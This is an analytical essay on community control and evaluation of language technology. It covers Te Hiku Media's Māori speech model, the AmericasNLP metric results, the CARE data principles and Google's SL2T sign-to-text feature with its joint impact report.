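Te Hiku's specialists distinguish faults that block a release from faults that can wait. Te Hiku refused to release the model because it mishandled the regional pronunciation used by the five tribes who own Te Hiku. The model also confused *ko* and *kua*, two tense markers, but this could wait because either word was grammatical in the sentences concerned. That rule may suit broadcast transcripts, but a clinic would need a stricter one, since readers notice gibberish more easily than a fluent sentence with the wrong tense.

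The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write "h" whenever it heard one. They added about 90 hours from the public campaign, which included many regional voices, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The pronunciation came back, the error rate improved further, and Te Hiku released the model. Because the engineers added both kinds of data, it is unclear how much each helped.

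Everyone who wrote the paper works for Te Hiku, so it gives only one side's account. Still, this is the clearest case in which a community's judgement overruled a better score. Te Hiku could do this because it employed the specialists, held the recordings needed for the repair and controlled the release.

Te Hiku also controls reuse through its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which restricts the data to uses that benefit Māori. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the licence covers all partnerships with outside organisations. Other owners of recordings can set terms for Te Hiku. One agreement described by RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, forbids any reuse beyond what the parties agreed. In return for access, the owner also gets a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use.

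### Disputes over te reo Māori

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Te Hiku's team objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked who gave the developers "the right to create a derived work" from Indigenous data (quoted in Willison, 2023), and asked the same about FLEURS, the speech benchmark that FLEURS-ASL extends to signing. Accurate transcripts would not resolve this objection, because it concerns permission to use the data.

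The dispute is also about quality. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that global companies accept a lower standard of Māori pronunciation and involve no proficient speakers. Jones leads a competitor, so he has an interest in the comparison. The argument over data continued in November 2026, when the technologist Amber Craig urged Māori to keep their data from large companies (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

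Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori commentator, argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that automatic recognition and translation of the language are colonisation whoever builds them, including Māori. Taiuru supports this with traditional stories that warn against recording the voice. Taiuru also criticises Māori who coin technical terms and don't share them, or who charge for dictionaries. A community organisation can therefore face criticism both for capturing the language and for restricting access to it.

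A recent project to synthesise Māori speech deals with a problem closer to that of signing avatars, because a synthetic voice, like a synthetic signer, copies a way of speaking or signing that belongs to particular people. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the researchers decided not to release the voice model publicly. Keegan, one of the researchers, is discussing guardianship with three tribes because "guardianship of this needs to sit with them" and not with the university.

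### AmericasNLP's judges and scores

*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks* (De Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested whether automatic scores for machine translation agree with speakers' ratings. Bilingual speakers rated machine translations from Spanish into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl, scoring 300 sentences per language from 1 to 5 for meaning and fluency. Teams could use 100 of the rated sentences in each language to develop a new score, and the organisers tested it on the other 200.

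The usual score for these languages is ChrF++, which compares short sequences of characters as well as words. It combines precision (P), as in BLEU, with recall (R), the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output:

ChrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β sets how much recall counts, and researchers usually set it to 2. A word with one wrong ending gets partial credit, whereas BLEU treats it as entirely wrong. This matters in languages like Nahuatl, which pack many meaningful parts into one word.

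The table shows two kinds of correlation between the scores and the speakers' ratings, averaged over the three languages. Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings agree.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| ChrF++ | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| RaaVa_5, the winner | 0.67 | 0.60 |
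| Tekio_1, which uses a trained language model | 0.65 | 0.63 |

De Gibert and colleagues conclude that neural methods far outperform the older scores, which is true for Pearson correlation with speakers' ratings. But the winning method ranked translations no better than ChrF++ on average, and a researcher choosing between systems mainly needs the right ranking. Its developers had fitted it to the speakers' ratings, which helps a score match the speakers' scale. Bribri was the only language with a clear gain in both correlation and ranking.

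Speakers had less influence over the content of the tests. For ten languages, the 2025 translation test used sentences that translators had taken from an existing English-based dataset. For Wayuunaiki, spoken in Colombia and Venezuela, it used Jules Verne and a Beatrix Potter story. The organisers paid translators and raters more than an average teacher's salary in their country and published the data. They also warned against using the systems, which were experiments, for real-world problems.

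The 2026 competition used subjects closer to the communities' own by asking systems to caption pictures of five Indigenous cultures. In the organisers' example, the Wixárika caption explains that people built the pictured structure both to store food such as maize and to live in. An outsider could describe the building accurately but miss both uses. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 27 systems wrote understandable captions that lacked detail and cultural knowledge.

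AmericasNLP's judging method had a flaw, however. Under its published rules, the automatic metric ChrF++ ranks all the systems, and human judges see only the top five. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, found that their Bribri captions scored 11.50 on the development set. A computer can store a letter like "ë" as one character or as an "e" plus a separate mark, and their system stored such letters differently from the reference captions. Converting the files to match raised the score to 17.02, although the captions looked the same on screen. A team that missed this could have been eliminated before any Bribri speaker read its captions.

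The same team's Guaraní score fell from 48.24 on the development set to 23.10 on the test set. Its system had seen other development captions as examples, which the researchers warn can inflate scores. A community that writes a test set should therefore keep part of it hidden.

### Pass marks without speakers

The usefulness of a pass mark depends on who does the rating. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) sets a minimum average rating of 3 for translations to count as usable in an emergency. Four evaluators compared machine translations into English with reference translations, so they didn't need to know the original languages. Each system was judged on 168 sentences per language.

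The method handles uncertainty well because a system passes only if its whole margin of error lies above 3. Lingala passed with both systems tested. Eritrean Tigrinya passed with one, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Dinka failed. Averages alone would not have shown that a result was inconclusive.

But the researchers chose the mark themselves. These ratings also covered translation into English, which helps an aid worker understand a patient. Dinka speakers would need to judge whether public health advice in Dinka was safe to follow. Deaf organisations could use the statistical rule but set the mark themselves, as the Flemish Sign Language Centre does.

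### What transfers to signing

Te Hiku's dialect test could be applied almost directly to sign-to-text systems. Signers from several regions would sign the same message, and the system should produce the same English for each. An update that started translating Maine's sign for PORTLAND as "purple" would fail, even if its average score had risen. Developers would have to fix the error before release or keep the old version.

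Community-written tests can also be adapted for sign languages by having Deaf people sign the material. They could record stories, arguments and appointments they consider important instead of translating English or German sentences, and Deaf translators could write the references afterwards. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, found clear differences between tests made with native speakers and unchecked machine-translated tests. It recommends using material written by native speakers.

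*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes *Samiksha*, a method for testing health chatbots in which community members and civil-society groups help decide what to test, how to build the test and how to score the answers. A Deaf version might take its topics from misunderstandings that patients remember from real appointments.

Masakhane's method of correcting the output works for sign-to-text systems, because a Deaf person with strong English can correct the English text. It doesn't work for text-to-sign systems, because viewers can't edit an avatar's signing in a video. They would have to sign the whole sentence again on camera, and there is no standard way to count the edits between the two videos. A written form of the language would make the comparison simple, but most signers don't use one. Instead, viewers could mark when each error occurs and whether it involves the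 hands, the face or the use of space.

The lack of a common written form also rules out ChrF++ for signing. Bribri's encoding problem resembles a problem with keypoint distances, which penalise a signer for holding both hands slightly lower. In both cases, researchers can check a metric by scoring two versions that speakers or signers consider identical. If the scores differ much, researchers shouldn't use the metric to choose which systems people judge.

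Anonymous judging doesn't transfer well to sign language. Raters can judge written translations without knowing which are human and which are machine, because the two look alike on a page. In signed video, viewers can usually see which signer is the avatar, and in a small community they may know the human signer personally. Using motion capture to show the human's signing through the avatar hides the difference, but adds the avatar's faults to the human version.

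Judges also lose their anonymity when they answer in sign. A Masakhane volunteer could send typed corrections, but a Deaf viewer who retells a message on camera shows their face, and blurring the face would remove part of the grammar. Two Deaf interviewers could instead score the retelling live and keep only the scores. This protects the viewer and lets researchers measure how far the interviewers agree, but nobody can check the scoring later.

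Community control is possible for Deaf signers but harder to organise than for Te Hiku, which answers to five named tribes and has three decades of its own recordings. Deaf signers live scattered among hearing people, and a national association may not represent Black signers, deafblind people or those who learned to sign late. Deaf clubs, schools and broadcasters may have useful archives, but the people in the recordings agreed to be filmed for other purposes.

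### The CARE principles and signed video

The CARE principles are rules for governing data about Indigenous peoples. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed them with the involvement of the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*. They complement the FAIR principles, which are meant to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. ARDC's *CARE Principles* says FAIR left out Indigenous peoples' rights and interests.

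The definitions below follow the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles*. The last column is one way to apply them to signing.

| Principle | Definition | Possible rule for signed video |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples can benefit from the data | The signing community gets the resulting tools, and a share of any income |
| Authority to control | Others recognise and respect their rights over the data | A Deaf-run body approves each new use, such as training an avatar |
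| Responsibility | Users of the data report how it supports self-determination and collective benefit | Developers publish who holds the videos, what they trained and how it performs for each group |
| Ethics | People's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Signers can withdraw, and nobody copies their face or signing style without permission |

Individual consent, which collections such as ASL Citizen obtained, covers only part of this. A signer might license videos for a commercial avatar while others in the region object to a company selling their dialect, or an association might approve a use that one of the signers rejects. Requiring both the signers and the association to agree would protect each side, but it would also let a small organisation block a project that many signers want.

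UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes the principles as guidance for data involving marginalised communities as well as Indigenous peoples. But they don't automatically give Deaf organisations the same claims as Indigenous peoples, whose rights also rest on land, tribal authority and a history of colonisation. Indigenous Deaf people may belong to two communities with a claim, so a project collecting data from Māori signers would need to involve both.

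CARE also conflicts with the usual way of running benchmarks, in which anyone can download the test videos. A Deaf organisation could keep the test private, run it and publish the scores, which would also keep the material out of training data. This is simple for sign generation, because developers need only the sentences and can send back finished clips. A sign-to-text system has to process the videos, so either the developer gives the organisation a working copy, which many companies would refuse to do, or the organisation gives up control of videos showing the signers' faces. Sending only keypoints would reduce the exposure, but it would exclude systems that need the full video and would not measure errors in keypoint extraction.

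## Google's sign-to-text release and its joint impact report

Google also chose keypoints over video when it brought sign-to-text translation to its phones. On 12 August 2026 it announced sign-language-to-text (SL2T), a model that translates American Sign Language (ASL) into written English. The Pixel 11 phones that offer it went on sale later that month. Unlike laboratory systems, whose mistakes reach researchers and volunteers, SL2T can introduce mistakes into people's messages and conversations.

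The feature works in two apps. In Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, the user signs to the front camera and English appears in the open text field. In Live Transcribe, which captions speech, a Deaf user can read what a hearing person is saying and sign a reply. The phone doesn't translate English into signing, so a Deaf person who finds written English hard gets little help understanding what the hearing person says.

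### From the camera to the English

Google DeepMind runs a program called MediaPipe Holistic on the phone to find the keypoints. The phone sends only these keypoints to a server, where SL2T translates them into English without using glosses. The translation appears while the person is still signing.

The coordinates hide the signer's face and room from Google, but not the message, which Google's server has to translate. Google can also change the model on its server without users installing anything, so a test from August may not describe the system people use in December.

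A system that shows text during signing may translate too early. Given the ASL sentence ME TIRED WHY? STUDY ALL-NIGHT, it could print "I'm tired. Why?" before the signer reaches the reason. Waiting improves the translation but slows the conversation. Early errors hardly matter in a text message, since the recipient sees only the final version, but in Live Transcribe the hearing person may already be answering a question the signer didn't ask. Google DeepMind says it worked on reducing the delay, but gives no figures for the delay or for how often the text changes after it appears.

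About a quarter of SL2T's 100,000 hours of training data is in ASL, roughly 18 times as much ASL as in YouTube-SL-25 and nearly 100 times the length of FSboard, the fingerspelling collection. Google DeepMind says it collected data with Deaf partners, but its announcement doesn't give their share of the hours, the share signed by interpreters, or the terms on which the signers took part. The data covers different levels of proficiency, which should help the system understand people who learned to sign late but conflicts with the European Union of the Deaf's demand that developers train only on deaf native signers.

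### What a score of 70 means

The announcement contains one benchmark result, a BLEURT score of 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a set of Wikipedia sentences signed by Certified Deaf Interpreters. The score does not mean that 70 per cent of the translations were right. Tanzer's small ASL system scored 37.2, and a native signer scored 64.6 on 40 of the clips. SL2T is therefore a large advance on earlier systems, and its score is good evidence that it captures the gist of carefully prepared signing.

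It is much weaker evidence that SL2T understands ASL better than a native signer does. The references are the English sentences the interpreters worked from, and a model trained on a lot of English may choose wording closer to Wikipedia's than a person translating freely would.

Google DeepMind calls the result "zero-shot" because the model did not train on this dataset, so it gained no advantage from training on these interpreters' videos. It may still have seen the English sentences somewhere else, a risk that Tanzer pointed out when he published the benchmark. Tanzer is also the first person named on SL2T's core team, so he helped build both the test and the system. Outsiders could check the result by running SL2T on new sentences, written after its training ended, to see whether it scores as well.

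The test also differs from everyday use. Its signers had hours to prepare and translated encyclopedia sentences, while a phone user might hold the phone in one hand and sign an address with the other. Georg and colleagues came closer to these conditions with FSboard, whose signers fingerspelled with one hand in front of a phone's selfie camera in a variety of places, but it tests only fingerspelling.

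### Five published translations

Google DeepMind also published five of SL2T's translations next to the original English.

| Subject | What the translation kept | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The Cook Islands | No cities, 15 islands, the names of the two main ones | Nothing important |
| A day of rugby | The 10 a.m. start, the rain that cleared up | The past became the present |
| Income tax | The two countries and both levels of tax | Rates that "can vary" now "vary" |
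| A feathered creature | Warm blood, feathers, two legs | "Prey" became "grey" and the claws disappeared |
| Great-grandchildren on another planet | The whole idea | A question became a statement |

Google DeepMind attributes the errors to rare signs, rapid fingerspelling, passive constructions, classifiers and missing context for tense. It gives "prey" as an example of rapid fingerspelling and the claws as an example of classifiers. The original compared the creature's claws to a velociraptor's, but the translation omitted the claws and compared the way it walks, which is a different claim that sounds just as reasonable.

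The rugby sentence contains the error most likely to cause trouble in ordinary messages. The original describes past games, but SL2T wrote "Games start at 10 a.m. in great weather." A friend reading that could take it as an invitation. ASL signers often establish the time once and then leave it unmarked, so a system that receives a single sentence has to guess the tense. The lost question mark matters less because the original was more a musing than a real question.

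Google chose these sentences, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They also contain no phone numbers or people's names, which are common in messages and hard to guess from context. If a system reads each digit correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-digit phone number right 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). A single wrong digit would barely lower a BLEURT score, and the reader would have no reason to doubt the number.

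### Text when nobody is signing

A phone camera also records people scratching their noses, drinking coffee and talking to someone else. A translation model may turn these movements into a sentence, because it is trained to produce fluent English and has to output something. Google DeepMind lists "preventing hallucination on non-signing inputs" among the problems it worked on, but does not say how often its model still produces invented text.

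Testers could measure invented text by filming people who are eating, waiting and gesturing, and counting the sentences the phone produces per hour. They would also have to measure how much real signing the phone ignores. A strict filter would reduce invented text, but it might discard sentences from someone who signs slowly or has a tremor. Those signers would get a blank screen, while a test that measured only invented text would show an improvement.

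A filter of this kind doesn't help when the system adds invented content during real signing, because the model has correctly detected that someone is signing. Only the signer can tell that a word in the text was never signed.

### Who can correct the draft

The main safeguard is user review. Now Toronto's *This is what AI should be used for* explains that people can switch between signing and typing to review or correct the text before they send it. This works well for Deaf people who read English easily. But Google DeepMind writes that deaf people vary greatly in how well they read and write, and those who gain most from signing instead of typing are often least able to check the result.

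According to Google DeepMind, its testers found signing in ASL faster, more natural and "more delightful" than typing in English. The announcement doesn't say how many testers there were, how well they read English or whether the time included corrections. These details would matter if, for example, two people each sent messages of about 20 words and one draft in five contained an error.

| Per message | Strong reader of English | Weaker reader of English |
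|---|---|---|
| Typing it | 40 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Signing it | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Reading the draft | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Correcting it, averaged over all messages | 4.5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Time saved by signing | 17.5 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Messages sent with an error | 2% | 10% |

As in the earlier example, the strong reader catches 90 per cent of the errors and the weaker reader catches half. Fixing an error takes the strong reader 25 seconds and the weaker reader 40. The weaker reader saves more than twice as much time, and so would have good reason to praise the feature despite sending far more wrong messages.

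One solution would be for a signing avatar to sign the English draft back in ASL, so the user could compare it with what they had meant. Someone who had signed about a bird of prey would notice the avatar signing GREY, even if they had missed the word in the text. Google DeepMind says it is working on sign generation. But an avatar that made mistakes would cause false alarms, and one that left out facial grammar could not show whether a question was still a question in the draft. A simpler step would be to highlight doubtful words, particularly names and numbers, and ask the user to confirm them.

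### What the impact report rules out

Google wrote a joint impact report on this first version with its AI Sign Language Advisory Committee (AISLAC), a group of Deaf organisations and experts. According to Now Toronto, the report says this version is for low-stakes uses such as messaging, online searches, note-taking and casual conversation. Google says the tool should not replace qualified interpreters in high-stakes settings. An article by Glenn (2026) has a firmer headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*.

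Google also acknowledges that the model can struggle with regional signs, grammatical details, facial expressions, rare signs and rapid fingerspelling. Researchers have found the same weaknesses in other systems. Google deserves credit for listing them, but users also need to know how often each one occurs. "Can struggle" could describe a system that misses one question in fifty or one that misses every other question, and someone might accept the first but reject the second.

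The warnings are also easy to miss. Nine days after the announcement, Google published a short guide by Yuan (2026), *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, which is closer to what a new owner would read. The guide says that the model analyses facial expressions but doesn't mention any limits on accuracy or use.

A keyboard is hard to restrict to low-stakes uses because people use the same one to message a friend or a hospital. The list of low-stakes uses includes searching the web, but someone might search for whether two medicines are safe together. Google DeepMind also suggests signing to its AI assistant, Gemini, to have it carry out tasks. If the translation drops the negation from "don't cancel my appointment", the assistant could cancel it before anyone has read the text. Asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse would reduce this risk.

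A good argument against stricter limits is that hearing people are free to dictate messages to their doctors even though speech recognition makes mistakes. A Deaf adult can reasonably expect the same freedom, and may prefer an imperfect message tonight to an interpreter next week. The comparison doesn't hold where the user can't read the draft well, since most hearing people who dictate can read what they have said. It also doesn't apply when a clinic hands a patient the phone instead of booking an interpreter. Because the patient didn't choose that risk, the rule against replacing interpreters should be stricter for institutions than for individuals.

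### How much the committee can decide

Google DeepMind says that Deaf perspectives shaped every stage of the project. Its announcement gives more detail about some stages than others.

| Stage | Deaf involvement described | Not stated in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived the project | Sepah's authority over later decisions |
| Data | Google collected data with Deaf partners | Who they were, and how much data they provided |
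| Evaluation | Deaf people took part in user studies | How many, what they did, who wrote the tests and what they found |
| Impact assessment | AISLAC co-wrote the report | Which organisations belong to AISLAC |
| Release | AISLAC guides deployment | Whether it can delay or refuse a release |

Sepah's role sets SL2T apart from most research. Only one of 111 papers in Lepp and colleagues' review involved users in defining the problem. Hickman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Britain. Signers there more often test finished systems than help design them, according to About Access' *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*.

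The committee's power is harder to judge. Google DeepMind says that communities "directly influence our development priorities", which fits level 2 on the scale that Lepp and colleagues use, where researchers take opinions seriously but make the final decision. The scale treats users and developers as separate groups, so Sepah's position doesn't fit it well. A Deaf employee may have more say over a product than an outside committee does, but also answers to the company that sells it.

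The clearest evidence of shared power would be a decision that went against Google's wishes. Te Hiku Media refused to release a speech model with a lower error rate because it mishandled a local dialect, and the Flemish Sign Language Centre set a pass mark for dictionary search. If AISLAC had a pass mark for questions, or had delayed the launch to fix a fault, publishing that would be better evidence than a list of meetings. The committee may have been responsible for the restriction to low-stakes uses, but a cautious company could have imposed the same limit without it.

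Co-writing the impact report gives Deaf organisations a chance to correct overstatements, but it also lends their credibility to the product. If they can't stop a release, they share responsibility for a system they don't control, and if it fails, their members may ask them why.

Google plans joint reports for all major sign language releases. An update to the model on the server could make one region's signs harder to recognise, but it might not count as a major release because no new product appears. The committee would need to test such updates too, or at least receive the results for each group before Google applies them.

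### Reactions since August

Press coverage has mostly repeated Google's account of the process. Notebookcheck's *Google Pixel 11 turns American Sign Language into typed text* says that Deaf professionals took part throughout, and SiliconANGLE (2026) presented the committee as a sign that Google would no longer leave deaf people behind. Neither article supports its claim with an interview with a committee member or a Deaf user.

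The Reddit comments that Now Toronto collected were largely enthusiastic. One user called the feature "something great for humanity". The article doesn't identify any of the commenters as Deaf, and one thought the feature would be good for "deaf and or mute people", though many Deaf people find the word "mute" insulting. The comments show that the idea appeals to the public, but they are not evidence of how good the translations are.

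A user also posted a video of the feature on Reddit. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* that the phone kept up with the person signing. This is useful evidence about speed outside Google's own presentation, but it comes from one person in one clip, and a viewer who doesn't know ASL can't tell whether the English matches the signing.

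Deaf reactions to an earlier Google model, SignGemma, were more divided. *Sign Language AI and SignGemma*, by the Australian Deaf organisation Deaf Connect, describes mixed feelings in the community, with questions about whether AI would replace interpreters and whether it could follow everyday conversation. *An interesting learning with SignGemma and the deaf community*, a set of informal notes by the software developer tiberriver256, lists similar complaints. These include that the money should go towards helping deaf people understand speech, and that hearing people would find the tool "good enough" and stop providing interpreters.

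SL2T's design partly addresses the first complaint, since dictation serves the Deaf user directly and Live Transcribe captions the other person's speech. The second complaint still stands. The reactions to SignGemma came before SL2T, so they can't show what Deaf people think of the new system after using it. The National Association of the Deaf's latest news in mid-November covered its own priorities and its court case over interpreters at White House briefings. It did not include the release, but that omission implies neither approval nor criticism.

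On 1 December, Google extended the feature to selected Motorola, Samsung and other Pixel phones. Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*, told readers that their phone was ready to be their "on-demand ASL interpreter". The phrase was the journalist's, not Google's, but less than four months after the release, a tool that should not replace interpreters was being described as one. The article also addresses hearing people who know someone who signs, and a manager who reads it could easily conclude that an employee no longer needs an interpreter for a meeting.

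Results from the Pixel 11 may not hold for the newly supported phones, because each phone extracts the keypoints itself and a different camera or a slower processor could affect the results. SignBuddy, the Flemish dictionary project, lost frames on slow computers. The newly supported phones are all recent models that need Android 17 and a set of Google AI features called Gemini Intelligence, so the differences may be small, but testers should measure them.

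### A test that outsiders could run

Unlike most research systems, SL2T is available to anyone with a supported phone, so a Deaf organisation could test it without Google's permission. The organisation could recruit 30 signers who differ in region, race, age, handedness and how well they read English. Each would sign 20 everyday messages, half of them one-handed, prompted by pictures so that nobody copies English word order.

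For every message, the organisers would save SL2T's first draft and the version the signer was willing to send. A fluent Deaf bilingual would then ask the signer, in ASL, what they had meant and compare both texts with the answer. The difference between the two error rates would measure how much users' corrections reduce errors, and for which signers.

The 600 messages would carry less information than 600 independent ones, because each person signs fairly consistently. If the correlation between two results from the same signer is 0.3, the 600 messages would give about as much information as 90 independent ones. An error rate of 10 per cent would then have a margin of about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether errors are rare or common, but not to compare small groups, so the organisers should publish each signer's results instead of drawing conclusions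 about, say, four left-handed people.

They should also record the date and the phone used and, with the signers' consent, film each message with a separate camera. Playing these recordings to the phone after an update would show which errors Google had fixed and which new ones had appeared. Filming a screen may disturb the keypoints, so a few signers would need to repeat their messages live as a check.
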